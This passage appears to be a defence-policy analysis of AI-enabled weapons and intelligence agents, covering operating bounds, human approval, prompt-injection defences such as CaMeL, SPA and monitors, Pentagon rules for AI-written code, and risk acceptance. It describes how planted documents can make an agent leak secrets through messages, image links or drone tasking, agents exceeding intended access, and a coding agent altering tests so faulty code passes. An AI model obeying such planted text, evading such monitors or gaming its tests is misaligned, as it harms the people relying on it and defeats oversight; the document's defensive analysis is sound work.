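When a system acts without approval, the planner can still limit the damage from one successful attack. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all or nothing, with few ways for operators to influence what it did. Operating bounds provide some of that control in advance, but an enemy can exploit each of them.

| Bound | What it limits | How an enemy could exploit it |
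|---|---|---|
| Area | Where a mistaken strike can happen | Keep launchers just outside the boundary, or send false navigation signals so that the system misjudges its position |
| Duration | How long a trick keeps working | Hide until the period ends |
| Target type | What the system may attack | Make a forbidden target look like a permitted one, or the reverse |
| Number of engagements | How many shots one trick can draw | Use up the allowance on decoys, then move the real launchers |
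| Loss-of-link behaviour | What the system does when nobody can reach it | Jam the radio link to force that behaviour |
| Agreement from an independent sensor | Shots based on one deceived sensor | Blind the second sensor so that the system never fires |

Some operating limits hold even when the model is wrong. A clock can end a mission after an hour, and a counter can end it after three shots, whether or not the model has identified its targets correctly. Developers should put these limits in ordinary software outside the model, so that fooling the model does not remove them. An area limit can work the same way if the system can determine its location accurately.

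A limit on target type is weaker, because the system usually relies on the model to tell one type from another. Patriot's only assigned air-defence role in Iraq was to shoot down missiles, and it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. That limit should have protected the Tornado, but the software classified the plane as something the battery was allowed to shoot.

A limit on the number of engagements is useful when the same decoy would otherwise keep drawing fire. If a trick would cause 30 mistaken shots before anyone noticed, a limit of three would prevent 27 of them. But if the system shuts down at the limit, the enemy can disable it for the rest of the day with three decoys. Returning to human approval is usually better than shutting down, if an officer is available.

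It is hard to decide what a system should do when it loses its radio link to the officer who approves its attacks. If it gains autonomy, an enemy can remove the officer's control by jamming the radio. If it stops, the enemy can disable it the same way. A drone hunting launchers can reasonably fly home, since missing a launcher is often less serious than mistakenly striking a shelter. A ship's gun facing incoming missiles may need to keep firing, but only at fast objects heading for the ship.

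An enemy who can trigger constant shutdowns may not need to fool the model. Repeated interruptions also tempt a unit to loosen the bounds or bypass them. The red team should therefore attack the bounds as well as the model, and report how many hours a day it can keep the system out of action and what resources that takes.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm a target can reduce the risk as much as a good reviewer does. Suppose a decoy has an 18 per cent chance of fooling the camera model and a 10 per cent chance of fooling a radar. If the sensors' errors are independent, the decoy fools both only 1.8 per cent of the time. But the system also misses more real launchers. If each sensor recognises 90 per cent of real launchers, both recognise only 81 per cent, so the system misses 19 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

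The system can use one rule for searching and a stricter one for firing. If it shows an analyst anything that either sensor detects, it misses only the 1 per cent of launchers that escape both. It can be set to fire automatically only when both sensors agree. An enemy who hides a launcher from one sensor might avoid an automatic strike, but an analyst would still see it.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail for different reasons. A full-sized sheet-metal decoy of a launcher could fool both the camera and the radar. The testers need to try the same decoy against both sensors and measure how often they fail together, because multiplying their separate error rates would underestimate that rate.

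### When approval is too slow

Requiring human approval may weaken missile defence. Hawley says that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too rushed for direct human participation, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that supervises too closely. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected the defence against them.

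Armed forces have also long used weapons that, under defined conditions, can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx shipboard gun, Aegis, Patriot, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Requiring approval for every shot would remove a capability that ships and bases already rely on.

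The time available for human approval varies widely. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres, which may be enough for an officer to look at a picture and decide. If 25 drones arrive together, the officer has four seconds for each. A commander could require approval in ordinary conditions and allow automatic fire only during a heavy attack. The Defense Science Board's figures support this, since nine missiles in a month did not require software to fire automatically among thousands of friendly flights.

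An enemy could exploit that arrangement by sending a swarm of cheap drones to trigger automatic fire just as friendly aircraft were returning. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would help if the air-defence software were also programmed not to fire into them. The corridors would have to change position and remain secret, or the enemy might send missiles down them.

Another response is to allow independent action only against objects with nobody on board. Shooting at a decoy drone wastes ammunition, and falling debris might hurt someone, but the harm is usually much smaller than from a mistaken strike on a vehicle or building. By the break-even rule, the case for independent action is strongest here, especially when waiting would lead to deaths.

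The Tornado case shows that a "missiles only" rule is unsafe when a crewed aircraft can meet the software's definition of a missile. A better rule would use physical features that no crewed vehicle shares, such as being too small to carry a person. Many attack drones would qualify, but a cruise missile might be harder to distinguish from a small plane. A radar station would not qualify because people work inside it, even though the weapon is aimed at equipment.

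The argument from missile defence does not carry over well to strikes on the ground. A launcher may drive away during a check, but the officer usually has more than a few seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that in the war against Iran, Maven gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. If software has already saved that much time, an officer can spend two more minutes looking at the video and still be far faster than before.

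## Limiting what the system may read, reach and change

An officer can examine a proposed strike before approving it, but an AI agent may open hundreds of files and run hundreds of searches in an hour, too many for anyone to approve individually. For these actions, the planner has to decide in advance what the agent can reach. Access often determines how much harm a successful attack does, because an enemy who takes control of an agent can use everything the agent can.

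### One agent with four levels of access

A hypothetical intelligence cell uses an agent to read captured and intercepted foreign documents. The enemy has planted hidden instructions in 1,000 of them. The agent usually ignores such text, and each document has only a 0.1 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. This assumes that the documents succeed or fail independently, which is more plausible if the enemy varies the wording. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, the developers would have to cut the success rate to about one document in 20,000. A red team would need some 58,000 clean trials to show that they had.

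The consequences depend on what the agent can do.

| What the agent can do | What one successful document could cause | Whether the cell can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the documents | A summary that is false or leaves out a unit | Usually, if an analyst goes back to the original |
| Also search classified files | Secrets in a summary where they don't belong, or a false comparison with other reports | Mostly, if everyone who sees the summary has clearance |
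| Also send messages | Secrets sent to the enemy, or false warnings sent to friendly units | No |
| Also task sensors | Drones over the wrong valley | The drones can return, but the cell has lost hours of coverage |

The 63 per cent is the same in every row. Making the model ten times more resistant would reduce it to about 10 per cent, and theft would still be possible in the last two rows. Taking away the agent's power to send messages or task sensors leaves the chance of a bad summary at 63 per cent, but the agent itself can no longer pass the files to the enemy.

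The table includes sensors partly because an enemy can watch them. If planted text makes the agent choose where to send a drone based on what the classified files contain, an enemy who watches the flight can learn about those files. By choosing among eight areas, the agent could reveal the answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a convoy will leave on Tuesday.

### Three kinds of access that should not meet

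Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. Willison argued that an attacker can easily use this combination to steal the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

The ways an agent can send out stolen data are easy to overlook. Willison notes that it can do so by loading an image from a web address or by showing the user a link to click. He cites a tool for GitHub, a site where developers store code, that had all three kinds of access. It could read public messages that anyone could write, open private code and publish changes.

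Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. Such a filter would let only 50 of the enemy's 1,000 documents through, which would cut his chance of success to about 5 per cent. These figures hold only if his documents are as easy to detect as the attacks in the vendor's tests. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters and beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time. If 900 documents got through, the enemy's chance would rise to about 59 per cent.

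Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developers must find another reliable check.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's version. An agent that read foreign documents and tasked drones, but held no secrets, would not have all three of his properties, though text planted in those documents could still make it send the drones away. Under Meta's rule, the agent would need supervision because the drones are a sensitive system.

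Each separation costs the intelligence cell something.

| What the cell gives up | What the agent can still do | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Search classified files and send messages, using only reports from trusted sources | It cannot read captured documents, which is why the cell wanted it |
| Sensitive data and systems | Read foreign documents and send out questions about them | It cannot tell whether a letter contradicts what the cell already knows |
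| Power to communicate or act | Read the documents, search the files and show an analyst the result | An analyst must send every report; at two minutes each, 60 reports take two hours a day |

The last option probably adds the least work for this cell, because its analysts already read the summaries. It would suit a missile-warning centre less well, because staff there may have only two minutes.

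Meta warns that its rule does not protect against what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. That label is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but a false summary may be all an enemy wants from an AI agent that summarizes intelligence. The cell would still need analysts to check a random sample of summaries against the original documents.

### Closing the exit before opening the document

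An agent's access can change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could start with internet access, then lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems, as long as the switch is one-way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to work out when such a switch is safe.

Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An attack counts as a leak only if it reveals something the enemy could not have learned by sending some message to the imaginary agent. For example, if an agent's job is to tell anyone who asks when an office is open, planted text that makes it give out those hours reveals nothing new.

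His main theorem concerns a monitor, trusted software that allows or refuses each of the agent's actions. The monitor withdraws every tool that planted instructions could make the agent use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the monitor never restores those tools, the instructions cannot cause a leak.

It matters when the agent loses the power to send information. If it reads an enemy letter and then a secret file before losing that power, text planted in the letter can make it send the secret. If it loses the power after reading the letter but before reading the file, the planted text can still make it send any secrets that were in its memory at the start. Meta's switch follows this second order, so it is safe only if the agent starts with nothing secret. That condition is hard to meet in intelligence work, where an analyst's question may itself be secret. For example,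 "Do these letters mention our source in the port?" would reveal to the enemy that the source exists.

The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action, and that when the model obeys does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. It also covers only leaks, so a monitor that refused every action would pass, as Dongol points out. The planner must therefore measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

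### Approving the exact message

A cell that has to send messages after reading foreign documents cannot withdraw the sending tool completely, so a person has to approve its use. Dongol shows that the protection depends on exactly what the person approves. If an analyst approves the next use of the tool, text planted in a document can make the system use that approval first to send a secret. The monitor then blocks the analyst's own message because the approval has already been used. If the analyst instead approves one exact message, the planted text can make the system send only that message.

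A small leak remains even then. If the secret happens to match the approved message, the message may leave a moment early, and an enemy who times replies could notice. Few cells need to worry about that, and approving each message is still much safer than approving the tool, for little extra effort.

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they have too many requests to check, so the cell should require approval only for actions it cannot undo. The agent could search and draft freely but would need approval to send a message or delete the only copy of a file. The cell can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

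### Separating the plan from the document

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent work with hostile documents without relying on the model to resist them. It builds on Willison's idea of using one language model to plan and another to read. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how it works. In the intelligence cell, an analyst might ask the agent to list the meeting places in some captured letters, check them against classified reports and send the result to the northern desk.

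1. The planning model sees the request but none of the documents. It writes a short program that reads the letters, extracts the places, searches the reports and sends the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and gives the letters to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, such as a list of places.
3. The software keeps a record with each piece of data, showing where it came from and who may receive it.
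4. Before using a tool, the software compares those records with the tool's rules. One rule might be that classified material can go only to people with clearance. Another might be that the recipient's address must come from the analyst and never from a letter.

If a letter contains an order to send the files abroad, the second model may be fooled, but it has no tool for sending them. The planning model never receives the order, so the program stays the same. Planted text can still make the second model return the wrong meeting place, and the analyst would then get a false answer even though the process had followed every rule.

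The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. The results reported for CaMeL and FIDES, a related design, are strong, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs of this kind reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30 per cent.

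Some of that loss comes from fixing the plan in advance. CaMeL cannot carry out a request to follow up anything interesting in the letters, because the next step would depend on what they contain. That rules out much of an intelligence analyst's work. FIDES is more flexible because it lets the planning model read a document in full, but it then restricts what the agent can do for the rest of the task.

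CaMeL also depends on people writing correct and complete rules for each tool, as Girrens and Wang point out. It treats the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted, so it offers no protection against a sabotaged search tool or a disloyal analyst. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that systems like CaMeL often make exceptions that weaken their guarantees in order to stay usable, and it advises reviewers to examine those exceptions closely.

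### What newer designs gain and lose

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair to the protected ones. It measures what protected agents can do without human help, but in serious use unprotected agents would have to ask permission for every consequential action. The researchers' own design, Prudentia, gives the planning model the security rules so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. It asks a person only when it can't find such a way.

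In tests on AgentDojo with one OpenAI model, two systems that enforce security rules, Prudentia and FIDES, completed 59.1 and 50.1 per cent of the tasks without any approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent without approval. Security rules can therefore save reviewers' time, but Kolluri and colleagues assumed that reviewers would stop every harmful action, and real reviewers miss some.

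Prudentia also lets the user mark a document as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is useful when a colleague's message arrives by an untrusted route, but it would be a mistake with an enemy's letter, because the agent would then treat any instructions hidden in it as trusted.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results from one request to the next. In their example, an agent stores an invoice with a false bank account on Monday, and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. In the intelligence cell, a telephone number planted in one letter could become a surveillance target a day later. SPA keeps the security labels on stored items and shows the planning model only descriptions of those items. It also checks the whole plan before using any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA stops and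 does not let the model try again.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only, single requests | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and data checks, single requests | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan only, linked requests | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Fixed plan and data checks, linked requests | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Fixing the plan appears to have provided most of the protection, since only four of 949 attacks on single requests succeeded without the data checks. The checks stopped those four but also prevented almost half the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. These tasks usually failed because the plan used outside information in an action that required trusted information, although users often want the agent to do this.

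An agent that only drafts summaries may not need the data checks, while one that can send secrets probably does. The success rates are weak evidence for deciding when to use the checks, because the attacks came from the benchmark and did not adapt to SPA. Girrens and Wang say they barely tested delayed attacks through stored data. They also used only one small model, and a better model might complete more tasks.

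### Enforcing the limits outside the model

In several tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond the access their developers had intended. Because an agent may open a file even when told not to, software or hardware outside the model must enforce the limits, and testers must check that it does.

These limits are easier to test than the model's resistance to attack. A tester can assume that the enemy already controls the model, take the agent's place and try to reach every file, tool and network address. If the network blocks a connection, the wording of the enemy's planted document makes no difference. Testers therefore don't need to run 58,000 trials with such documents, though they can still overlook a badly configured server.

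NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit such mistakes frequently. It recommends testing the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. The three US agencies, which cover standards, signals intelligence and cyber security, wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train and evaluate "super intelligence" agents. US agencies adopted that term in autumn 2026 in place of "artificial intelligence".

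Its first technical recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the intelligence agent can open 400 files about one case instead of two million about everything, a successful theft exposes at most 400. But the agent may then miss a link to another case. A second agent that never reads foreign documents could search the wider archive when an analyst asks.

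The agencies also recommend restricting agents to a list of approved network addresses, where possible, and sending the traffic through a monitored gateway. A classified network can go further with a one-way link, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The cell could bring in foreign documents through the link, and an agent misled by planted text could not send anything back through it. But the agent also couldn't request a missing page from an outside system. Finished reports would still have to leave by another route, and someone would have to check them for secrets.

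Credentials are the passwords or digital keys that give an agent access. A key that works for one case and expires after 15 minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day. Expiry does not stop planted text from misdirecting the agent while the key is still valid. Short-lived keys can also lock out a ship or forward unit that loses contact with the server that renews them.

The planner should also limit access to the model. If an enemy needs 100,000 queries to build a useful copy, a limit of 200 a day per account would hold him up for 500 days with one account but only ten days with 50, so someone has to look for accounts that are working together. Most users need only the model's answers, not its weights, so very few people should be able to copy them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy the weights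 or run the model unmonitored.

### What an isolated network still lets in

Cutting a network off from the outside makes it harder for an enemy to break in or get secrets out. It does not keep out planted documents, because staff bring in outside documents for the agent to read. An attack that makes the agent leave a military unit out of a summary can work without any connection back to the enemy.

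Training data and parent models usually come from outside too. Copying a model onto the isolated network does not remove a backdoor it already has. Isolation can also delay repairs, since staff have to check each update and carry it across.

A disloyal employee who already has access could plant documents, change the labels on training pictures or copy the model onto a disc. The cell can require two people to approve changes to training data and prevent any one person from exporting the weights, but this slows the work and fails if the two conspire.

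Isolation can even make an attack easier if staff assume everything on the secure network is trustworthy. A captured letter is still enemy material after someone scans it onto a classified server, so its record should mark it as untrusted.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

AI coding agents raise the same problems, and the US armed forces now have rules for them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages teams to use AI to write software but treats the code as "unverified input". AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

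A coding agent can easily have all three properties in Meta's rule. It may read open-source code from strangers, work with the department's own code and change software that troops depend on. The instruction limits the second of these, access to the department's code, by allowing staff to enter non-public information only into approved AI services on the department's own systems. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) connects this rule with officials' concern about leaks. For work on the department's proprietary software, suppliers must guarantee that they will not use the department's data to train outside models, and allow audits.

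Human approval limits the third property, and it can work even if the reviewer doesn't know why the code is wrong. Planted text, a backdoor in the coding model or an ordinary error could each produce the same dangerous line, and the reviewer has a chance to stop it whatever the cause. The department also requires teams to record which models and versions they used.

The rules leave teams to judge which changes are critical. In the launcher system, a change to the counter that stops firing after three shots is clearly critical. Even a change to the map's colours could be critical if the same code passes coordinates to the artillery, because a mistake in it could send a strike to the wrong place. Teams should therefore classify a change by what the code can affect when it runs.

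They also need to decide what the agent can do before the code reaches a reviewer. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook for the department's software teams, warns that if nobody defines an agent's autonomy, the tool's default settings will determine it. An agent that can edit both the code and its tests could change a test so that faulty code passes. The department's review rules cover AI-written tests partly for reasons like this, but keeping the final tests where the agent cannot change them would be safer still.

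## Who accepts the risk, on what conditions, and when approval ends

Limits on a system's role, access and autonomy do not remove all risk, so a named official has to decide whether to accept what remains, a formal decision called risk acceptance. The official signs knowing that the system could fail and that an enemy might cause the failure. If nobody signs, a unit may keep using a weak system without anyone having decided that it should.

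### Seniority rises with severity

Pentagon acquisition policy assigns an official to accept each level of risk under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

| Risk level | Example | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | An accident that would kill someone and will probably happen at some point in the equipment's life | The acquisition chief of the army, navy or air force |
| Serious | The same accident, when it is unlikely but possible | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
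| Medium | An accident that would leave someone with a permanent partial disability and is unlikely but possible | The programme manager |
| Low | A trivial injury that is unlikely but possible | The programme manager |

Before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree.

This scheme is easy to misapply to a weakness that an enemy can exploit. If a team rates a deadly decoy attack as unlikely, perhaps only because nobody has yet seen one, the decision moves down from the acquisition chief to the programme executive officer. When nobody can defend a probability estimate, it is safer to let severity alone determine who accepts the risk.

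A model that many units share raises a similar problem. Ten programme managers could each accept a medium risk from the same model, even though one trick might make all ten systems fail on the same day. Someone with authority over all ten programmes should sign off on the shared model.

Britain makes named "duty holders" responsible for risk to life, an arrangement that military aviation adopted after the Nimrod Review. A commander close to the activity, such as the head of an air station, must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If it is not, the commander refers it to a more senior duty holder. The most senior is normally the head of the service. For AI, the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 adds a senior officer for responsible AI in each major part of the ministry.

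In either country, the official who signs the approval needs enough authority to choose a different option. An official who can't assign more analysts, for example, may accept a risk only because they can't arrange anything safer.

### Why one system may need several approvals

Suppose the army arms the drones in the launcher system and wants the software to propose strikes. Different offices would examine safety, cybersecurity, legality and weapons policy, and all of them could miss that a plywood decoy fools the model.

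| Approval | What the office asks | How it could overlook the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the system hurt someone by accident? | Engineers may count only failures that nobody intended |
| Cybersecurity | Could an intruder read, alter or disable the system? | The enemy never enters the network |
| Legal review | Can the army lawfully use this weapon as it plans to? | Lawyers may rely on accuracy figures from tests without an enemy |
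| Weapons policy | Do commanders and operators keep enough control over the use of force? | Senior officials do not review weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected |

The cybersecurity approval is usually an authority to operate, formal permission to run software on the department's networks. Software with this permission may still be bad at recognising launchers. The Pentagon's new software rules also depend on such approvals. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, for proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that are explicitly authorised and meet the requirements in the department's AI cybersecurity guide.

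A separate rule, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires Britain to review whether new weapons are legal. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

Separate approvals make sense because assessing a network and applying the law of war require different expertise. But the official who accepts the risk should read all the results together, alongside the assurance case, and ask which office dealt with each weakness the red team found.

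### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group means a particular formation of tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. A drone sent to destroy any launcher it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous, even though an officer chose the kind of target.

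The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it.

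The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and they cover deliberate deception. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of suppliers, so a weapon fooled by a decoy counts as having failed. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data, which an army might need if its drones suddenly encountered trucks with zebra stripes.

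However, the directive sets no numerical limit. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The Department of Defense adds that it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This leaves room to weigh gains against losses, but somebody still has to decide what level is acceptable.

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. These officials must verify that tests accounted for possible enemy actions, that lawyers have completed their review, and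 that a monitoring regime can detect changes in the surroundings, the data and how people use the weapon.

Many systems are exempt or outside the directive altogether.

| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks drone images for analysts | No, because it is not a weapon system |
| An agent that reads captured documents | No, for the same reason |
| A drone that attacks a launcher after an officer selects it | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
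| A drone that finds and attacks launchers while an officer watches | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A ship's gun that fires at a salvo of missiles while a sailor watches | No, because it defends a crewed ship against an urgent attack on it |

The senior review depends on a weapon's autonomy and purpose, and very little on how much people rely on its software. An officer who has four seconds to accept a proposed target still counts as having selected it, and the tank crews who fired on their own side in Waltzman and Szayna's scenario also selected their targets. An exemption from this review is therefore not evidence that a system needs little scrutiny.

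The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, while CSIS had called the review process "incredibly rigorous". These judgements can both be right, because even a rigorous review has no effect on a weapon that is exempt from it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but wants an update rather than a completely new approach.

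### What NSPM-11 changed, and what is still missing

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It replaced Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to assess, test and monitor others that could do serious harm.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. NSPM-11 does call for rigorous testing and security measures, and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. It also calls for AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. But it leaves most of the detail to documents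 that officials had yet to write.

The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a revised Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive is still the best public guide. It is likely to change, however.

Defence and intelligence leaders had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit two further documents. One was a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, including baseline security practices. The other was a set of standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, and for maintaining high-security systems in service. Neither document seems to have been public by December. Officials may still have met the deadline, because NSPM-11 asked them to submit both for review before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified. Until the standards are published, a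 planner outside government can't check whether they cover adaptive attacks.

Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to have a policy on the security of its AI systems, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering with models. The act does not set a level of risk at which a commander must stop using a system. The Arms Control Association describes stricter Senate proposals, but these were only a committee's draft for the following year.

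### Doctrine that expects more autonomy

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that humans initiate actions at present, but that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

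The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and says that commanders remain responsible regardless of the tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

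Doctrine tells forces how to fight but does not approve particular weapons, so the chapter does not remove the need for a senior review. It does show the direction planners expect to take. The department's January 2026 memo, quoted by KJZZ, points the same way, calling for an AI-first force "across all components, from front to back". An official who approves a system for restricted use should expect pressure to expand that use, and should write down in advance what evidence would justify expanding it.

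The department is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. It plans to give the command powers like those of an armed service, and in a memo of 30 November it asked staff to discuss them with Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Congress may well not act, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described its support as uncertain in early December. Under the current Directive 3000.09, the command could not approve its own autonomous weapons, because the directive names the reviewers by office. The revised version should keep that separation, because a command created to spread autonomous weapons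 quickly is badly placed to judge when one is too weak to use.

### What the Government Accountability Office found in practice

A Government Accountability Office review of 14 October 2026 surveyed officials from ten AI projects and found operational risks in six projects and uncertain monitoring in three. Four of the ten officials also said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which a 2021 memo set out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are guidance, not binding rules. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

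Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7 and 65 per cent. The answers also came from people working on the projects, who may have forgotten a monitoring plan or understood "aligned" differently.

The review's findings about the whole department are more reliable because they do not depend on the sample. The department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to help the armed services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more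 collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period.

The Pentagon agreed to settle the council's duties and deal with the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. A planner therefore can't assume a central office will notice when a project's monitoring lapses, so the approval should name the person who does the monitoring. These problems don't show that any particular system is unsafe.

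### Who may restrict use, the supplier or the state

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is partly about who decides whether a model is too weak for a task. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

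Anthropic's position is somewhat like a manufacturer's warning. The people who trained a model often know more about its failures than the customer does, and a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a reason not to sell it for that use. But a company is not accountable to voters for how a country defends itself. If every supplier set different limits, a commander might not know in a crisis which tools the unit could use.

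The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops rely on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's broad principles to become requirements in government contracts.

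A switch that lets the supplier disable a system during an operation is itself a weakness, because the supplier, or an enemy who breaks into the supplier's network, could use it at the worst moment. A written limit that both sides agree on before delivery does not create that danger. Without the rule against unapproved changes, a supplier could silently update a model and make last month's tests irrelevant, though the rule may mean that urgent repairs have to wait for approval.

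Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were interim, and neither decided who should set the limits. A planner who wants to use the company's models needs to check the latest order first.

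A supplier's doubts about its model are evidence, whoever wins a dispute over how the model is used. The government may have the right to overrule the supplier, but doing so doesn't make the model more reliable. If a supplier warns that a model is unreliable for choosing targets, the official who wants to use it that way should answer the warning in the assurance case.

### Conditional approval

An official can approve a stated use for a limited time and set out what will change the decision, instead of refusing or giving unlimited approval. A conditional approval for the launcher system might look like this.

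| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Marking suspected launchers for analysts; nobody may order a strike from a mark alone |
| Version | The model, cameras and software that the red team tested |
| Assumed enemy | Can download the parent model but has no copy of the adapted one |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature |
| Monitoring | Ten disguised launchers a week in the normal video, and random checks of unmarked footage |
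| Tighten if | The system finds five or fewer of the ten |
| Suspend if | Someone has altered the model, or a mark has led to a strike on a decoy |
| Consider wider use if | The system meets a threshold, fixed in advance, in tests of the wider use |

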